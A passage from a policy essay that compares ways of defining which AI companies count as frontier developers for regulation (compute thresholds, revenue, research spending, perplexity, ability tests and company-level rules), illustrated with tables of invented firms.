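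If Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models is right, a relative limit would now be 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in the state laws. But it would rise whenever someone trained a larger model. If a rival completed a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the limit would become 5 × 10²⁶, and a developer with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ would leave the frontier class although its model was no less dangerous. Developers also need to know the limit before they start training, which is hard when many of them keep their compute totals secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting the totals and publishing a new limit once a year.

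Revenue is much easier to check than compute because accountants audit it, and it also shows who can afford to comply. But it is a poor measure of what a company has built, and a well-funded laboratory can have no revenue for years. A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory. Research spending is also harder to keep low, since a developer has to pay for chips and staff before it can train anything. However, companies have some freedom in what they call research, and a spending test stops covering a firm that learns to do more with less money.

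Tests of ability measure the danger most directly, and what they measure would not change as budgets grow or training becomes more efficient. But their results come late, and someone has to decide which models to test. OpenAI has proposed a measure between compute and ability. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 the company published how the perplexity of its models had improved in pre-training and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it would reflect improvements in training methods that a count of operations leaves out.

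OpenAI suggested perplexity for tracking the pace of progress, not for identifying frontier developers. To use it for a legal threshold, a regulator would need every developer to measure it in the same way on the same hidden text. Perplexity also would not measure abilities that a model gains after pre-training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole, as American law already does with banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. The company's duties would cover unreleased models, security and the way it runs its systems, so it would matter less which models had passed a compute threshold. They don't claim that this should be the only kind of AI regulation. The law would still need a test for which companies to cover, and Ball's draft statute uses $1 billion of AI research spending over 36 months.

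Sacks would rather have no threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval. Companies of any size would pay for the harm they caused. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and a start-up could not pay for a catastrophe.

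### Four companies under each test

Some invented companies illustrate the differences. A large laboratory has completed the largest training run in the world. An efficient developer publishes its models' parameters, and its best model performs as well as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train three years earlier. A cloud company rents out most of its chips but has trained a small general-purpose model of its own.

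| | Large laboratory | Rich new firm | Efficient open-model developer | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Revenue a year | $30 billion, all from AI | None | $100 million | $80 billion |
| AI research spending a year | $20 billion | $1.5 billion | $200 million | $400 million |

The next table shows which firms each test would cover, assuming the new firm has spent at these rates for one year and the others for three years.

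| Test | Large laboratory | Rich new firm | Efficient open-model developer | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
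| Ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier | Yes | Yes, if its methods are as good | Yes | No |
| Ball's company test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every test covers the large laboratory, so the choice of test hardly matters for the few companies that everyone already calls frontier developers. It matters much more for the rich new firm, which the relative limit and the 10²⁶ threshold both exclude even though it has the money to train a much larger model next year. Research spending is a useful warning because the firm has to spend money before it can train that model.

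The cloud company shows why revenue alone is a poor test. It earns far more than $500 million, mostly from renting out chips, but its own model is small. Ball's test covers it because $400 million a year comes to $1.2 billion over three years. The company owns enough chips to begin a frontier run as soon as its customers' leases end, so whether covering it is a mistake depends on what it does next.

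Only the ability test covers the efficient developer, but a regulator would first need a reason to test its model. Benchmark results and download figures, which are public for most open models, could provide that reason. The Commission can already designate a model based on such evidence. The state laws would need a new clause to allow this, and a court would want to know what level of ability the clause required.
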